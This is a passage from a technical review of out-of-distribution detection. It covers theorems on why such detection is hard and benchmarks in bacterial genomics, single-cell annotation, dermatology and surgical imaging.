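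Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that the same thing happens in ReLU networks, whose units pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and inside each region every logit is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. If almost any input is multiplied by larger and larger numbers, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves, because the number of regions is finite. From then on each logit changes at its own steady rate, so the gap between the fastest-growing logit and the rest widens without limit, and the largest probability approaches 1.

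The proof assumes that no two classes have identical weights within a region, which is almost always true of a network after normal training. Dividing all the logits by a constant before applying softmax, a common correction for overconfidence, doesn't help because the gap between them still grows without limit.

The theorem only covers inputs that can grow indefinitely. As Hein and colleagues point out, it does not apply directly to photographs, because pixel values have a fixed range. The risk is greater for a model that reads laboratory results. If someone enters a blood-glucose value in milligrams per decilitre where the model expects millimoles per litre, the number is 18 times too large.

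A radial basis function network becomes less confident far from its training data. Each logit is a sum of bumps centred on the training examples. The bumps fade with distance, so far from the data all the logits approach zero and each of K classes gets a probability close to 1/K. For ReLU networks, Hein and colleagues added noise images to the training set and penalised confident answers on them, which also lowered confidence on photographs from unrelated datasets. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds a class that provably comes to dominate the original ones far from the data. But a photograph of a kangaroo on a road is not far away in this sense, because its pixel values and most of the scene are ordinary.

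### Flagging inputs of low density

An alternative is to ignore the classifier and estimate the training distribution. Some generative models, which learn to produce new images resembling their training data, can also compute a probability density for any image. A detector could then flag low-density images as novel. Christopher Bishop proposed this idea for neural networks in 1994.

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested this with a model called Glow. They trained one copy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, then gave it photographs of house numbers. They trained another on pictures of clothing, then gave it handwritten digits. The results below are in bits per dimension, where a lower figure means a higher density.

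| Training images | New images of the same kind | Foreign images |
|---|---|---|
| Animals and vehicles | 3.464 | 2.389 (house numbers) |
| Clothing | 2.958 | 1.833 (handwritten digits) |

Both models assigned higher density to the foreign images. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so a difference of 1.075 bits per number adds up to about 3,300 bits. On average, the density of an image of a house number was about 2 to the power of 3,300 times that of an image of an animal or vehicle. A detector that flagged low densities would have done worse than chance.

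Nalisnick and colleagues found the same pattern in two other types of generative model, and stopping training early did not prevent it. It also occurs with bacterial genomes. It does not hold in reverse, however, as a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher densities to images of animals and vehicles. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) notes that unfamiliar data tend to get higher densities when they are simpler than the training data. In *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) found that models like Glow learn how neighbouring pixels relate, which has little to do with what a picture shows. In a smooth image each pixel is easy to predict from its neighbours, so the density is high whatever the subject.

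Researchers disagree about what has gone wrong. One explanation is that a region of high density can hold very little probability. If a coin lands heads 75% of the time, the most probable single sequence of a thousand tosses is all heads, but it will almost certainly never occur, because almost all the probability belongs to the enormous number of sequences with about 750 heads. House numbers might likewise have a high density in a region too small to hold much probability. In that case a detector should flag densities that are unusually high as well as unusually low. A follow-up by the same group, *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019), tried this and succeeded on many of the difficult pairs of datasets, but results for a given pair varied drastically from one generative model to another. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative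 Models* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2020) also starts from the mismatch between dense and typical regions.

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, attribute the failure to errors in the models instead. Nobody would expect to draw a house number from the population behind CIFAR-10, so the true density there should be zero and the models are wrong. They show that a tiny error is enough to make a model give foreign images a higher probability than familiar ones. Suppose there are a million equally likely familiar images and 10,000 foreign ones that never occur, and a model wrongly gives 1% of its probability to the foreign images, divided equally among them. Each foreign image then has a probability of 0.01/10,000, or 1.00 in a million, and each familiar one has 0.99 in a million. Every foreign image therefore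 has a higher probability than every familiar one, although 99% of the images the model generates are familiar. The model's average log probability on familiar images falls only from −13.82 to −13.83, a change that a developer would be unlikely to notice.

In 2024, *Resultant* still described the fundamental reasons for the failure as unresolved. Whichever explanation is right, a developer cannot assume that a model's density will identify novel inputs just because the model produces realistic samples and scores well on familiar test data.

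### Density depends on how the data are recorded

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that even a perfect estimate would not solve the problem. A density is an amount of probability per unit of some scale, and the choice of scale is arbitrary. If z = f(x) is another way of recording the same measurement, then

p(z) = p(x) / |f′(x)|

Where f stretches the scale, the probability spreads out and the density falls. Where f compresses the scale, the density rises.

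Suppose x is the absolute temperature of a machine part, scaled to run from 0 to 1, with probability density p(x) = 2x, so hot readings are more common than cold ones. A second instrument records the heat the part radiates, which is proportional to x⁴. The derivative of x⁴ is 4x³, so the density on the second scale is 2x/(4x³), or 1/(2x²).

| What the instrument records | Density when x = 0.1 | Density when x = 0.9 |
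|---|---|---|
| Temperature, x | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| Its square, x² | 1 | 1 |
| Radiated heat, x⁴ | 50 | 0.62 |

A detector using temperature would flag the cold part as the anomaly, one using radiated heat would flag the hot part, and one using the square could not tell them apart. All three densities are exactly right and describe the same parts in the same condition.

Le Lan and Dinh prove that, if the density is positive everywhere, a choice of scale can give the points almost any densities. In two or more dimensions, the choice can even swap the densities of an ordinary point and an odd one while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. Such a swap also defeats the test for unusually high densities. Photographs have no natural scale, since the camera's sensor, its processing and the file format all affect the pixel values.

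Zhang and colleagues reply that a density of zero stays zero on every scale. If novel inputs never occur in the training distribution, a perfect density model gives them a density of zero and so detects them all. Le Lan and Dinh answer that adding even a tiny amount of Gaussian noise to the images would give every possible image a positive density. Zhang and colleagues admit that their assumption can't be tested. No finite set of photographs can show whether images of house numbers have zero density or just a very small one in a distribution of animal and vehicle images.

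Dividing the density of x among novel inputs by its density among familiar ones avoids the problem of scale, because the factor |f′(x)| appears in both and cancels. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and novel inputs follow one of the same width centred on 2. Inputs of 2 and −2 have the same density among familiar inputs, but 2 is about 7 times denser among novel inputs than among familiar ones, while −2 is about 400 times denser among familiar inputs than among novel ones. Multiplying the ratio by the odds of novelty before seeing the input gives the odds afterwards, which Chow's rule requires. However, calculating the ratio requires specifying how novel inputs are distributed.

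### No detector for every novelty

Mathematically, no detector can work for every possible kind of novelty without that information.

Zhang and colleagues consider a detector that judges one input at a time by a fixed score, which can use perfect knowledge of the training distribution. Their only technical condition is, roughly, that different inputs can share a score. They prove that for some novel distributions, the detector flags novel inputs exactly as often as familiar ones, and so does no better than random guessing.

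Suppose familiar inputs are rolls of a fair die, and novel inputs are rolls of a loaded die that always lands on six. Each face of the fair die has a probability of one sixth, so a score based on that probability is the same for a six as for any other roll. A hundred rolls would reveal the loaded die, but a self-driving car has to respond to each scene as it arrives.

This result is less alarming for safety than it sounds, because a six is an ordinary roll. When the score is a density, the undetectable distributions in the proof consist of inputs that the training distribution already contains, in different proportions. If a model handles those inputs well, receiving more of them poses no danger. A score is more worrying if it is the same for a familiar deer and an unfamiliar kangaroo.

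In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), which extends a 2022 conference paper, Fang, Li and colleagues ask whether a detector can learn to tell familiar inputs from novel ones using only familiar examples. They call detection learnable if a single training procedure approaches the lowest achievable error as the number of examples grows, at a rate that holds for every pair of familiar and novel distributions under consideration.

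If those pairs include every possible distribution, detection is not learnable. The difficulty comes from inputs that could be either familiar or novel. Suppose a detector has been trained on deer but not kangaroos, and a blurred shape in the headlights might be either. The detector should accept the shape if kangaroos are rare in use and raise an alarm if they are common, but it cannot learn how common they are from any number of deer photographs.

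Fang and colleagues show that detection can remain unlearnable even when familiar and novel inputs never coincide, if the detector can express only a limited variety of rules. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, prove that it can remain unlearnable even without any limit on the rules, and disprove a conjecture from the 2022 paper. The idea behind their counterexample is that familiar inputs are all the numbers between 0 and 1 except one, and the novel input is always the missing number, so even a sample of a billion familiar numbers does not show which one is missing.

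They also show that if a share α of inputs is novel, no learning procedure can guarantee an expected error below α(1 − α). If one input in ten is novel, this bound is 9%, while a system with no detector, which accepts everything, has an error of 10%.

### Assumptions that make detection learnable

Detection becomes learnable once developers know something about how novel inputs differ from familiar ones. In the simplest case, every novel input is known to be more than a distance τ from every familiar one. The detector can then accept anything within τ of a training example and flag everything else. It never accepts a novel input, because none is that close to a training example. Its only mistakes are false alarms on familiar inputs farther than τ from every training example, and these become rarer as the training set grows.

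Garov and Chaudhuri also show that a smoothness assumption can replace the gap. If a density cannot change faster than a known rate, and familiar and novel inputs never coincide, then one kind must be rare near the other. Their results distinguish cases where developers can say in advance how many examples are enough from cases where they cannot.

| What developers can assume | Can a detector learn? | Can they fix the number of examples in advance? |
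|---|---|---|
| Familiar and novel inputs never coincide | No | No |
| A known gap separates them | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has a known maximum size |
| They never coincide, and one of the two densities has a known limit on how sharply it changes | Yes | Yes, on the same condition |
| They never coincide, and familiar inputs fill a region without dents or holes, with a continuous density | Yes | No, in two or more dimensions |

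The last column matters for planning data collection. Where the entry is "no", the procedure will finish eventually, but a developer cannot promise in advance that a given number of photographs, such as a million, will be enough.

Fang and colleagues add further cases where detection is learnable, such as when there are only finitely many possible inputs and the detector can express nearly any rule for dividing them. They conclude that it is learnable for images when novel pictures clearly differ from familiar ones in both content and style, which most researchers call far novelty. They also warn against expecting one algorithm to work everywhere.

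A finite number of examples can still be far too many to collect. If familiar inputs filled a cube with 3,072 dimensions, one for each number in a CIFAR-10 image, cutting every side in half would create 2 to the power of 3,072 cells, and a detector that relied on nearby examples would need examples from most of them. Real photographs occupy a tiny part of that cube, and developers usually measure distance between features, the quantities a network computes just before its logits, instead of pixels. Whether there is a gap between deer and kangaroos then depends on which features the classifier has learned.

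### Detectors built on classifiers

Li and colleagues think this dependence is a fundamental flaw. Most detectors take their scores from a classifier. Some measure how far an input's features are from those of the training data. Others, such as maximum softmax probability, measure how unsure the classifier is about the label. Neither quantity is the probability that the input came from outside the training distribution, and training only pushes a classifier to learn what helps it choose between its own labels.

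Their clearest demonstration uses a network that they trained on images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks from CIFAR-10. It classified 95% of images from those categories correctly. They then gave it images of dogs and measured novelty by Mahalanobis distance, which is the distance from an input's features to the centre of the nearest class, adjusted for how widely the features vary. The AUROC was 0.537, barely better than chance. The features of dogs almost entirely overlapped with those of cats, which is unsurprising because a network can tell a cat from an aeroplane or a truck without learning anything that sets cats apart from dogs.

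Three categories make an extreme case, so Li and colleagues also examined four networks whose training covered the thousand categories of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. They trained a simple linear classifier, which they call an oracle, on the features of both familiar and novel images. Developers of real detectors do not have the novel images to train on. Even the oracle could not cleanly separate familiar images from the most difficult set of novel classes. They treat its remaining errors as irreducible for any method that uses those features. This slightly overstates the result, because the oracle can only draw flat boundaries, and a more flexible classifier might do better.

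A second test suggests that some of the useful information is present but hard to find. The team used the novel images to choose the combinations of features that best separated them from the familiar ones, then recalculated Mahalanobis distance using only those combinations. This improved the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But for one of the networks, the combinations that worked best on one set of novel images made detection worse on others, so a developer who doesn't know what kind of novel images to expect cannot know which features to use.

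Scores based on a classifier's uncertainty have a different weakness. Many ImageNet photographs show several things, such as a desk with a keyboard and a mouse, and a classifier is rightly unsure which label to give them. Li and colleagues found that these scores distinguished such photographs from images of novel classes with an AUROC of only around 0.6. Classifiers also often gave confident labels to pictures of striped textures, which belong to no ImageNet category. With the threshold set to pass 95% of familiar images, more than 60% of novel images also passed, on average across 14 networks.

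The team then examined the usual remedies:

- **Outlier exposure.** Developers add miscellaneous images to the training set and teach the classifier to be unsure about them. This improved detection of new classes on most of the benchmarks, though not on handwritten digits. It also reduced accuracy by more than 10% on known classes with an altered appearance, the very inputs on which a driver would want the model to be right.
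- **An extra "unknown" class.** A network learned to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the unknown. It then correctly rejected bottles and cans but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines than like cups.
- **Ensembles.** An ensemble is a group of networks whose disagreement serves as a sign of novelty. Li and colleagues argue that with unlimited familiar data the networks would all agree, although novel inputs would still exist. They did not test this on an ensemble. Their experiment used a related statistical approximation on the last layer of one network, where detection did get worse as the data increased.
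- **Scale.** The largest network they tested had learned from images gathered across the internet. Its oracle still had an AUROC below 0.95 on the hard novel classes, and the best practical detector did worse.

*Dense Out-of-Distribution Detection by Robust Learning on Synthetic Negative Data* reports that training on examples from outside the known classes, through outlier exposure or an extra class, can reduce the overlap between familiar and novel features. This is compatible with less favourable findings, because the benefit depends on how closely those examples resemble the novel inputs that come later.

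The argument about ensembles is less convincing. Enough familiar data can determine a single linear layer, as in the experiment, but may not determine how a large, flexible network behaves on inputs unlike that data. The members of an ensemble could then still disagree about those inputs, however much familiar data they shared.

### Noticing what is missing

Novelty detectors built on classifiers often work, which is puzzling if classifiers contain so little information about novelty. *The Familiarity Hypothesis* (2022), by Dietterich and Alexander Guyer, proposes that these detectors work by responding to the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. A classifier trained to recognise deer has units that respond to features such as antlers and slender legs. A photograph of a light aircraft activates few of these units, so the logits stay low and the detector flags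 the image as novel without having detected anything about the aircraft.

The hypothesis predicts where such detectors will fail. If a photograph shows a familiar object beside a novel one, the familiar object's features keep the score low, so a detector that scores the whole picture could miss a kangaroo beside a cyclist. Dogs pass as cats in the three-category network for a similar reason, because they have all the features the network uses to recognise cats. A detector may also raise a false alarm for a pedestrian who is mostly hidden behind a van, because few familiar features are visible.

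Dietterich and Guyer therefore agree with Li and colleagues about the mechanism, but their account gives more reason to think such detectors can be useful. A lack of familiar features is a reasonable sign of novelty when the classifier knows many features and each picture contains one main object. Street scenes meet the second condition poorly because they usually contain many objects. Developers can partly fix this by scoring regions of the image separately, so that the familiar features of a cyclist don't mask a kangaroo elsewhere in the picture.

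### Why an imperfect detector can still be worth having

The impossibility theorems concern the worst conceivable novel inputs, which don't arise on roads or in hospitals. Nobody chooses the objects on a motorway so that their scores match those of ordinary cars. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data have helpful properties, such as a gap or a smooth density, and because the cases detectors handle are closer to average than to worst. This is a plausible conjecture, but it is less reassuring where someone is deliberately trying to fool the system.

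A detector also doesn't need to be perfect to reduce harm. Suppose that one input in 10,000 is novel, that the model gets every novel input wrong, and that an error is 1,000 times as bad as a handover. A detector that catches half of the novel inputs prevents an average loss of 0.5 × 1,000/10,000, or about 0.05 handovers per input. It therefore reduces total harm if it flags fewer than about 5% of familiar inputs. Under the same assumptions, a detector that catches a tenth of novel inputs must flag fewer than about 1% of familiar inputs to reduce total harm.

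Li and colleagues' criticism mostly holds despite this reply. The calculation depends on the share of novel inputs the detector catches, and their results suggest that this share varies greatly with the kind of novelty. A detector that catches half of all novel inputs might catch every light aircraft but no kangaroos. It would be useless against a common hazard in Australia, even if its average over all novel inputs looked acceptable.

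### What an engineer can take from the theorems

If a supplier promises that a detector will catch any novel input, without assuming anything about what novel inputs are like, an engineer can reject the claim without running a test. No detector that also lets familiar inputs through can keep that promise. It helps to ask which assumption the supplier is making. It might be a minimum distance in some set of features, a limit on how sharply a density can change, or a collection of images that represents future novel inputs.

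The theory also distinguishes a detector's false-alarm rate from its miss rate, the share of novel inputs it fails to flag. Developers can establish the false-alarm rate from familiar data alone, provided those data represent ordinary use. By the rule of three, a detector that raises no alarm on 3,000 fresh familiar images probably has a false-alarm rate below 1 in 1,000. Developers have no corresponding calculation for the miss rate across all novel inputs. A test on 3,000 kangaroo images gives a miss rate for kangaroos, and extending it to wombats requires an assumption about how wombats resemble kangaroos.

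Writing the assumption into the safety case lets engineers check it against what happens in operation. If the case depends on novel objects lying at least a certain distance from every familiar one in the network's features, engineers can measure that distance for each new object that the fleet reports, and a single object inside the limit refutes the assumption. No theorem can confirm the assumption beforehand, so engineers have to test a particular network on kangaroos to find out whether it keeps them that far from deer.

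## Experiments with newly discovered bacteria, cell types and diseases

Novel inputs occur naturally in biological data. A blood or wastewater sample contains DNA from many organisms, which a sequencing machine reads as short strings of four letters: A, C, G and T. A classifier then assigns each string to a known group of organisms, but many strings belong to none. *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2019) cites estimates that 60% to 80% of sequences come from bacteria not yet classified. *MLR-OOD* (Bai, Ren and Sun) cites much the same research more cautiously, describing the share as "up to" 60% to 80% in some environments. *METAGENE-1* (2025), which describes a model for pandemic monitoring trained on DNA from human wastewater, also reports many unknown or unclassified sequences in its samples.

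If 70% of the sequences are novel, a classifier that always answers will be wrong at least 70% of the time, even if it identifies every known bacterium correctly. Unlike in driving, most inputs here are novel. The errors can also affect patients, because doctors choose treatments for infections such as sepsis based on which bacterium they find. *Enhancing Open-World Bacterial Raman Spectra Identification by Feature Regularization* (2023), which identifies bacteria from the light they scatter, says the biggest clinical concern is a classifier that confidently identifies a new bacterium as a known one.

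### Bacteria split by date

Ren and colleagues designed a test for this problem. In September 2018 they downloaded 11,672 bacterial genomes from a public catalogue and labelled each by genus, the rank above species. The familiar classes were 10 genera with genomes from before 2011, including *Salmonella*, *Staphylococcus* and *Mycobacterium*. Another 60 genera, whose first genomes dated from 2011 to 2015, were the novel examples for tuning the detectors. The final test used 60 more genera, whose first genomes dated from 2016 onwards. The team cut all the genomes into strings of 250 letters, a common length for the sequences that sequencing machines produce.

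The familiar sequences in the final test also came from genomes released in 2016 or later, so a detector could not score well just by recognizing differences between old and recent data.

The team first tried flagging sequences of low probability. They trained a neural network on the 10 familiar genera to predict each letter from the letters before it. Adding up the logarithms of its predictions gives the log-probability, or log-likelihood, of a whole sequence:

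log p(x) = Σ log p(x_d | x₁, …, x_{d−1})

The density of a photograph depends on the choice of scale, but DNA sequences avoid this problem because their letters are discrete. The method still did poorly on them, with an AUROC of 0.626.

The main cause was GC-content, the percentage of DNA letters that are G or C, which ranges from 16.5% to 75% among bacteria. It strongly affected the probability the network gave to a sequence, so a sequence from a new genus could score as highly as a familiar one because of its overall mix of letters, even if it contained no pattern typical of the 10 genera.

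### Removing the background

To correct for this, Ren and colleagues treated each sequence as a combination of a background part, x_B, which reflects general statistics such as GC-content, and a semantic part, x_S, which contains patterns specific to the familiar genera. If the parts are independent, then p(x) = p(x_B) p(x_S). Nobody can cleanly separate them in a real sequence, so the team trained a second network, the background model, on copies of the training sequences in which they had replaced randomly chosen letters, usually 10% to 20% of the total, with other letters. This breaks up the specific patterns but preserves much of the general composition.

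The new score is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, with p₀ for the background model:

LLR(x) = log p(x) − log p₀(x) ≈ log p(x_S) − log p₀(x_S)

If both networks model the background equally well, its contribution cancels and only the specific patterns affect the score. A low score suggests novelty. Two invented sequences show the effect:

| Sequence | log p(x) | log p₀(x) | LLR(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
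| From a familiar genus | −335 | −341 | 6 |
| From a new genus | −325 | −326 | 1 |

The new sequence has the higher probability, so a detector using log p(x) would rate it as the more familiar of the two, while the likelihood ratio correctly rates it as the less familiar.

The background model stands in for the unknown distribution of novel inputs. Using it amounts to guessing that novel bacteria look like mutated versions of known ones, and its success depends on how accurate that guess is.

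On the 60 test genera, the results in 2019 were as follows:

| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.525 |
| Log-likelihood | 0.626 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.634 |
| Ensemble of 20 classifiers | 0.695 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.732 |
| Likelihood ratio, with a penalty on large weights in the background model | 0.755 |

The same correction worked far better on images, raising the AUROC from 0.089 to 0.994 for a model trained on pictures of clothing and tested on handwritten digits. Digits look very different from clothes, while the old and new genera are mixed together on the same family tree. The likelihood ratio did better on genera that were genetically further from the familiar ones, with a correlation of 0.57 between distance and AUROC.

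A detector with an AUROC of 0.755 makes many errors. At a threshold where the likelihood ratio correctly classified 80% of one group, it misclassified 47% of the other. Suppose a detector catches 80% of novel sequences and wrongly flags 47% of familiar ones, and 700 of every 1,000 sequences are novel. It lets through 140 novel sequences and 159 familiar ones. Almost half of the sequences that reach the classifier therefore come from bacteria it cannot identify. Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection in Machine Learning Models*, acknowledged that the method was not accurate enough for real applications.

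### Later results on the same bacteria

*Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan, 2021) reported an AUROC of 0.775 on the same test, using a network that had first learned to fill in missing letters in unlabelled DNA. Giving the detector ten labelled sequences from each of the 60 test genera raised the AUROC to 0.86, and the best result with a few labelled sequences per genus was 0.88. Those genera were no longer novel to the detector, so the higher figures are relevant to a laboratory that wants to recognise a new bacterium it has already found, but provide little evidence of how well the detector would flag one on first encounter.

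Bai and colleagues improved the detection of unfamiliar bacteria on first encounter without using any examples of them. They trained a separate network on each of the 10 familiar genera. To score a sequence, they took the highest log-probability that any of these networks assigned to it and subtracted its log-probability under a Markov chain, a simple model that predicts each letter from the few before it. They fitted the Markov chain to the test sequence itself, so the subtraction corrects for sequences that are easy to predict merely because they are repetitive.

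For sequences of at least 1,000 letters, the AUROC was above 0.9. Most of the improvement over the likelihood ratio came from modelling the genera separately. Longer sequences make the task easier for every method, so this result is not directly comparable with the AUROC of 0.755 on 250 letters. But laboratories usually join short sequences into longer ones before analysing them, and many of the joined sequences reach 1,000 letters. The method also beat the likelihood ratio on sequences released between October 2018 and October 2021, although these sequences came from the same 60 novel genera.

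Bai and colleagues also trained models on six viral families and tested them on 20 others. Their method was less accurate on viruses than on bacteria, possibly because viruses mutate quickly and the training set was small. Maximum softmax probability had an AUROC below 0.5, which means that the classifier tended to be more confident about unfamiliar viruses than familiar ones. A laboratory that accepted only the most confident predictions would therefore tend to accept wrong labels for unfamiliar viruses.

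Joining short sequences can also create mixtures, in which one stretch comes from a known bacterium and another from a new one. These mixtures scored between entirely known and entirely new sequences. A single threshold accepts or rejects the whole mixture, even though only part of it is new.

Some working tools screen for far novelty but not near novelty. *Taxonova*, a classifier that identifies bacteria mainly from one widely shared gene, has no novelty detector of its own. A separate program first checks that the input resembles that gene, and anything else comes back as "Unclassified". This check would reject random letters or an unrelated gene. An undiscovered bacterium should still reach the classifier, because it has its own version of the shared gene.

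### Withholding a type of cell

Cell biologists face a similar problem. Single-cell RNA sequencing measures which genes are active in each cell of a tissue sample, and annotation tools identify each cell's type by comparing it with a labelled reference collection. The most important cell type in a sample may be missing from the reference. According to *An overview of computational methods in single-cell transcriptomic cell type annotation*, cells of unseen types in and around a tumour may hold information about how the disease will progress or respond to treatment.

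Researchers test the tools by removing a known cell type from the reference and leaving it in the sample. A good tool should label those cells "unknown" and still name the others. *A comparison of scRNA-seq annotation methods* did this with immune cells at three levels of difficulty, removing first all T cells, then only CD4+ T cells (a major subtype), and finally only naive CD4+ T cells, which have not yet encountered the molecule they respond to. Even when all T cells were removed from the reference, the best two tools, CHETAH and a support vector machine with a rejection option, labeled fewer than half of them "unknown". Results worsened as the removed group became narrower, and the tools also made more mistakes on the known types.

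The choice of withheld cell type and scoring method can change which tool looks best. *scSuperAnnotator* removed alpha cells, which make the hormone glucagon, from one reference collection of pancreatic cells, then annotated four other collections. scPred ranked first, and CHETAH, one of the best tools at rejecting unknown T cells, ranked near the bottom. But the ranking combined five measures of overall agreement with the true labels, so errors on known cells could also lower a tool's rank. Someone looking for undiscovered cells would need errors on known and unknown cells reported separately.

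Newer tools reportedly reject novel cells better. *scAgent* (2025), an annotation system built around a large language model, labelled 96% of novel cells as unknown in tests that included cancer cells in the liver. *SpikGPT* (2025) also withheld pancreatic alpha cells and rejected any cell whose highest predicted probability was below 0.95. It labelled a large proportion of the alpha cells "unknown" and misclassified few cells of other types.

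A tool can easily achieve a high rejection rate on novel cells if it also rejects many known ones. Labelling every cell "unknown" would catch 100% of the novel cells. *CaliMem* (2026), which includes a blood-cell test with unseen types, therefore rules a classifier invalid if it gives a known label to fewer than half of the known cells. The rule would still accept a tool that wrongly rejected 49% of them. In a sample of 10,000 cells with 500 cancerous ones, a tool that caught 96% of the cancer cells and wrongly rejected 49% of the rest would send 480 cancer cells and 4,655 ordinary ones for review. Only about 9% of the flagged cells would be cancerous.

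The balance between these errors depends on the threshold, which is 0.70 in *CaliMem* and 0.95 in *SpikGPT*. *Cell-type annotation with accurate unseen cell-type identification using multiple references* criticises earlier tools for relying on default thresholds, because the choice can greatly affect their accuracy. Unlike an experimenter who knows which cell type is missing, a biologist with a fresh tumour sample can't check which threshold works, and may get a very different result from the published one.

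### Skin conditions outside the list

A prominent test involving diseases was the 2019 challenge run by the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), an academic and industry project that collects images of skin lesions. Teams received 25,331 training images in eight diagnostic categories. The 8,238 test images also included a ninth category, absent from the training set, for conditions that belonged to none of the eight.

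Combalia and colleagues (2022) analysed the results in *The Lancet Digital Health*. On a subset of the test images, the algorithms outperformed expert dermatologists in most categories, but on conditions absent from training they were right 6% of the time, compared with 26% for the experts. The top 25 algorithms labelled 47.1% of the images of unseen conditions as malignant. In a clinic, many of those patients would have unnecessary biopsies. A classifier could also delay treatment by mistaking a rare cancer for a harmless mole, and an average over all unseen conditions does not show how often this happens.

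The experts scored only 26% in this comparison, but they worked from images, while a dermatologist who sees a patient can also feel the lesion, ask how long it has been there and order a test. Their score is therefore a poor guide to how well a clinic would do after an alarm, but it suggests that some unseen conditions are hard to recognise from a picture alone.

Roy and colleagues at Google (2021) used some rare skin conditions to train a classifier to detect others. They trained it to recognize 26 common conditions and divided the rare ones into separate groups for training, tuning and testing. Each rare condition in the training group had its own "abstain" class. For each new image, the classifier added up the probabilities of all these classes, and a high total suggested a condition outside the common 26. Fort and colleagues note that keeping separate labels for the known outliers worked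 better than merging them into one class.

This is outlier exposure with more realistic examples than miscellaneous photographs, but the next rare condition may still look more like a common one than like earlier rare ones. Roy and colleagues also compared systems by the approximate clinical harm of their mistakes, which is closer to Chow's rule than comparing them by AUROC.

### Medical scans and surgery

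The largest of these comparisons is the 2025 benchmark by Gutbrod and colleagues. Alongside the Alzheimer's classifier, they trained a model to recognise dividing cells on tissue slides and another to recognise instruments in videos of gallbladder surgery. They tested 24 detectors on 14 datasets. Three of the detectors give a sense of the range, with these AUROCs for near novelty:

| Model's task | Maximum softmax probability | ViM | MDSEns |
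|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing cells on slides | 0.559 | 0.627 | 0.918 |
| Surgical instruments | 0.502 | 0.811 | 0.971 |
| Alzheimer's disease on brain scans | 0.535 | 0.984 | 0.995 |
| Average | 0.532 | 0.807 | 0.961 |

ViM combines the classifier's logits with a measure of how far an input's features deviate from the directions in which training features usually vary. MDSEns measures Mahalanobis distance at many layers of the network, including the earliest, which respond to simple properties such as edges and colours.

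Gutbrod and colleagues warn that MDSEns's apparent clear lead may be misleading. It separated novel slides almost perfectly when they came from a different scanner, institution and species, but did much worse when only the type of cell changed. Much of its success therefore came from detecting differences in how images were made, and a hospital using it to detect new diseases could find that it mainly flags images from new scanners. Its developers also have to use examples of novel inputs to weight the layers.

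Maximum softmax probability was close to guessing on all three tasks. When the team set thresholds to accept 95% of familiar images, it also accepted 92% of near-novel ones on average, compared with 49% for ViM. The Alzheimer's classifier's outputs for the "cognitively normal" class were nearly the same for familiar scans and for scans with stroke lesions. If nobody else read the scan, a patient with brain damage from a stroke could receive a normal result with the usual confidence.

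The surgical model was sometimes even more confident on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones. When it labelled an image "grasper", its average confidence was 79% on familiar images and 94% on frames of robotic kidney surgery in pigs, which contained different instruments. The features of the new instruments clustered near those of the grasper, and the classifier seems to have used "grasper" for tools that did not clearly match another class.

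Far-novel inputs were not always easier to detect. The surgical model's far-novel images showed eye operations and growths in the bowel. On these, AUROC fell from 0.811 to 0.553 for ViM and from 0.502 to 0.325 for maximum softmax probability. This may be partly because the model had a "no instrument" label, which it assigned to pictures of the bowel with high confidence. That label could well be correct for a picture that shows only a growth, so an evaluation of failure detection would count the confident answer as a success, although an evaluation of novelty detection counts it as a miss.

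The rankings also differed from those on everyday photographs. Detectors based on internal features tended to do better on medical images, and those based on the classifier's outputs did better on ImageNet. Gutbrod and colleagues suggest that medical images vary less and belong to fewer classes, which may keep the features of familiar images closer together. They have not established the cause, but a hospital should not choose a detector from a ranking based on everyday photographs.

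### How the designs compare

The simplest way to test a detector is to use a foreign dataset, but this can make detection look too good or too bad. *Uncertainty-Aware Image Classification In Biomedical Imaging Using Spectral-normalized Neural Gaussian Processes* (2026) trained one model on blood cells and tested it against unrelated images, such as those of the colon and heart, with an AUROC between 0.97 and 1.00. A second model, trained to classify amyloid plaques (protein deposits), had an AUROC below 0.5 on another collection of plaques with the same class labels. The first result shows that the detector can tell blood from colon tissue. The second may not be a failure, because the classifier might label the new plaques correctly. Neither result measures how well a detector would detect a blood disease missing from its training data.

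Datasets used as novel inputs can also come from different equipment, which gives a detector a shortcut. *Enhancing Clinical Classifier Robustness with Deep Representation Learning Based OOD Detection* (2026) includes a useful safeguard against this. It uses 2,801 brain-tumour samples and 1,086 samples of sarcoma, a cancer of bone and soft tissue, and treats each collection as the source of novel inputs for the other. Laboratories had measured the two collections on different versions of a DNA chip, so a detector could have separated them by chip alone. But six classes appear in both collections, and samples from those classes count as familiar whichever collection they come from, so a detector that only recognised the chip would wrongly flag some of them and score lower. Other benchmarks could do the same wherever two collections share classes.

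Withholding a class from a single collection removes most of the differences in equipment, but the experimenter decides what counts as new. This choice largely determines how hard the test is, because removing all T cells leaves a much larger gap in the reference than removing only naive CD4+ T cells. Experts also already know how to recognise the withheld class, which may not be true of the next discovery.

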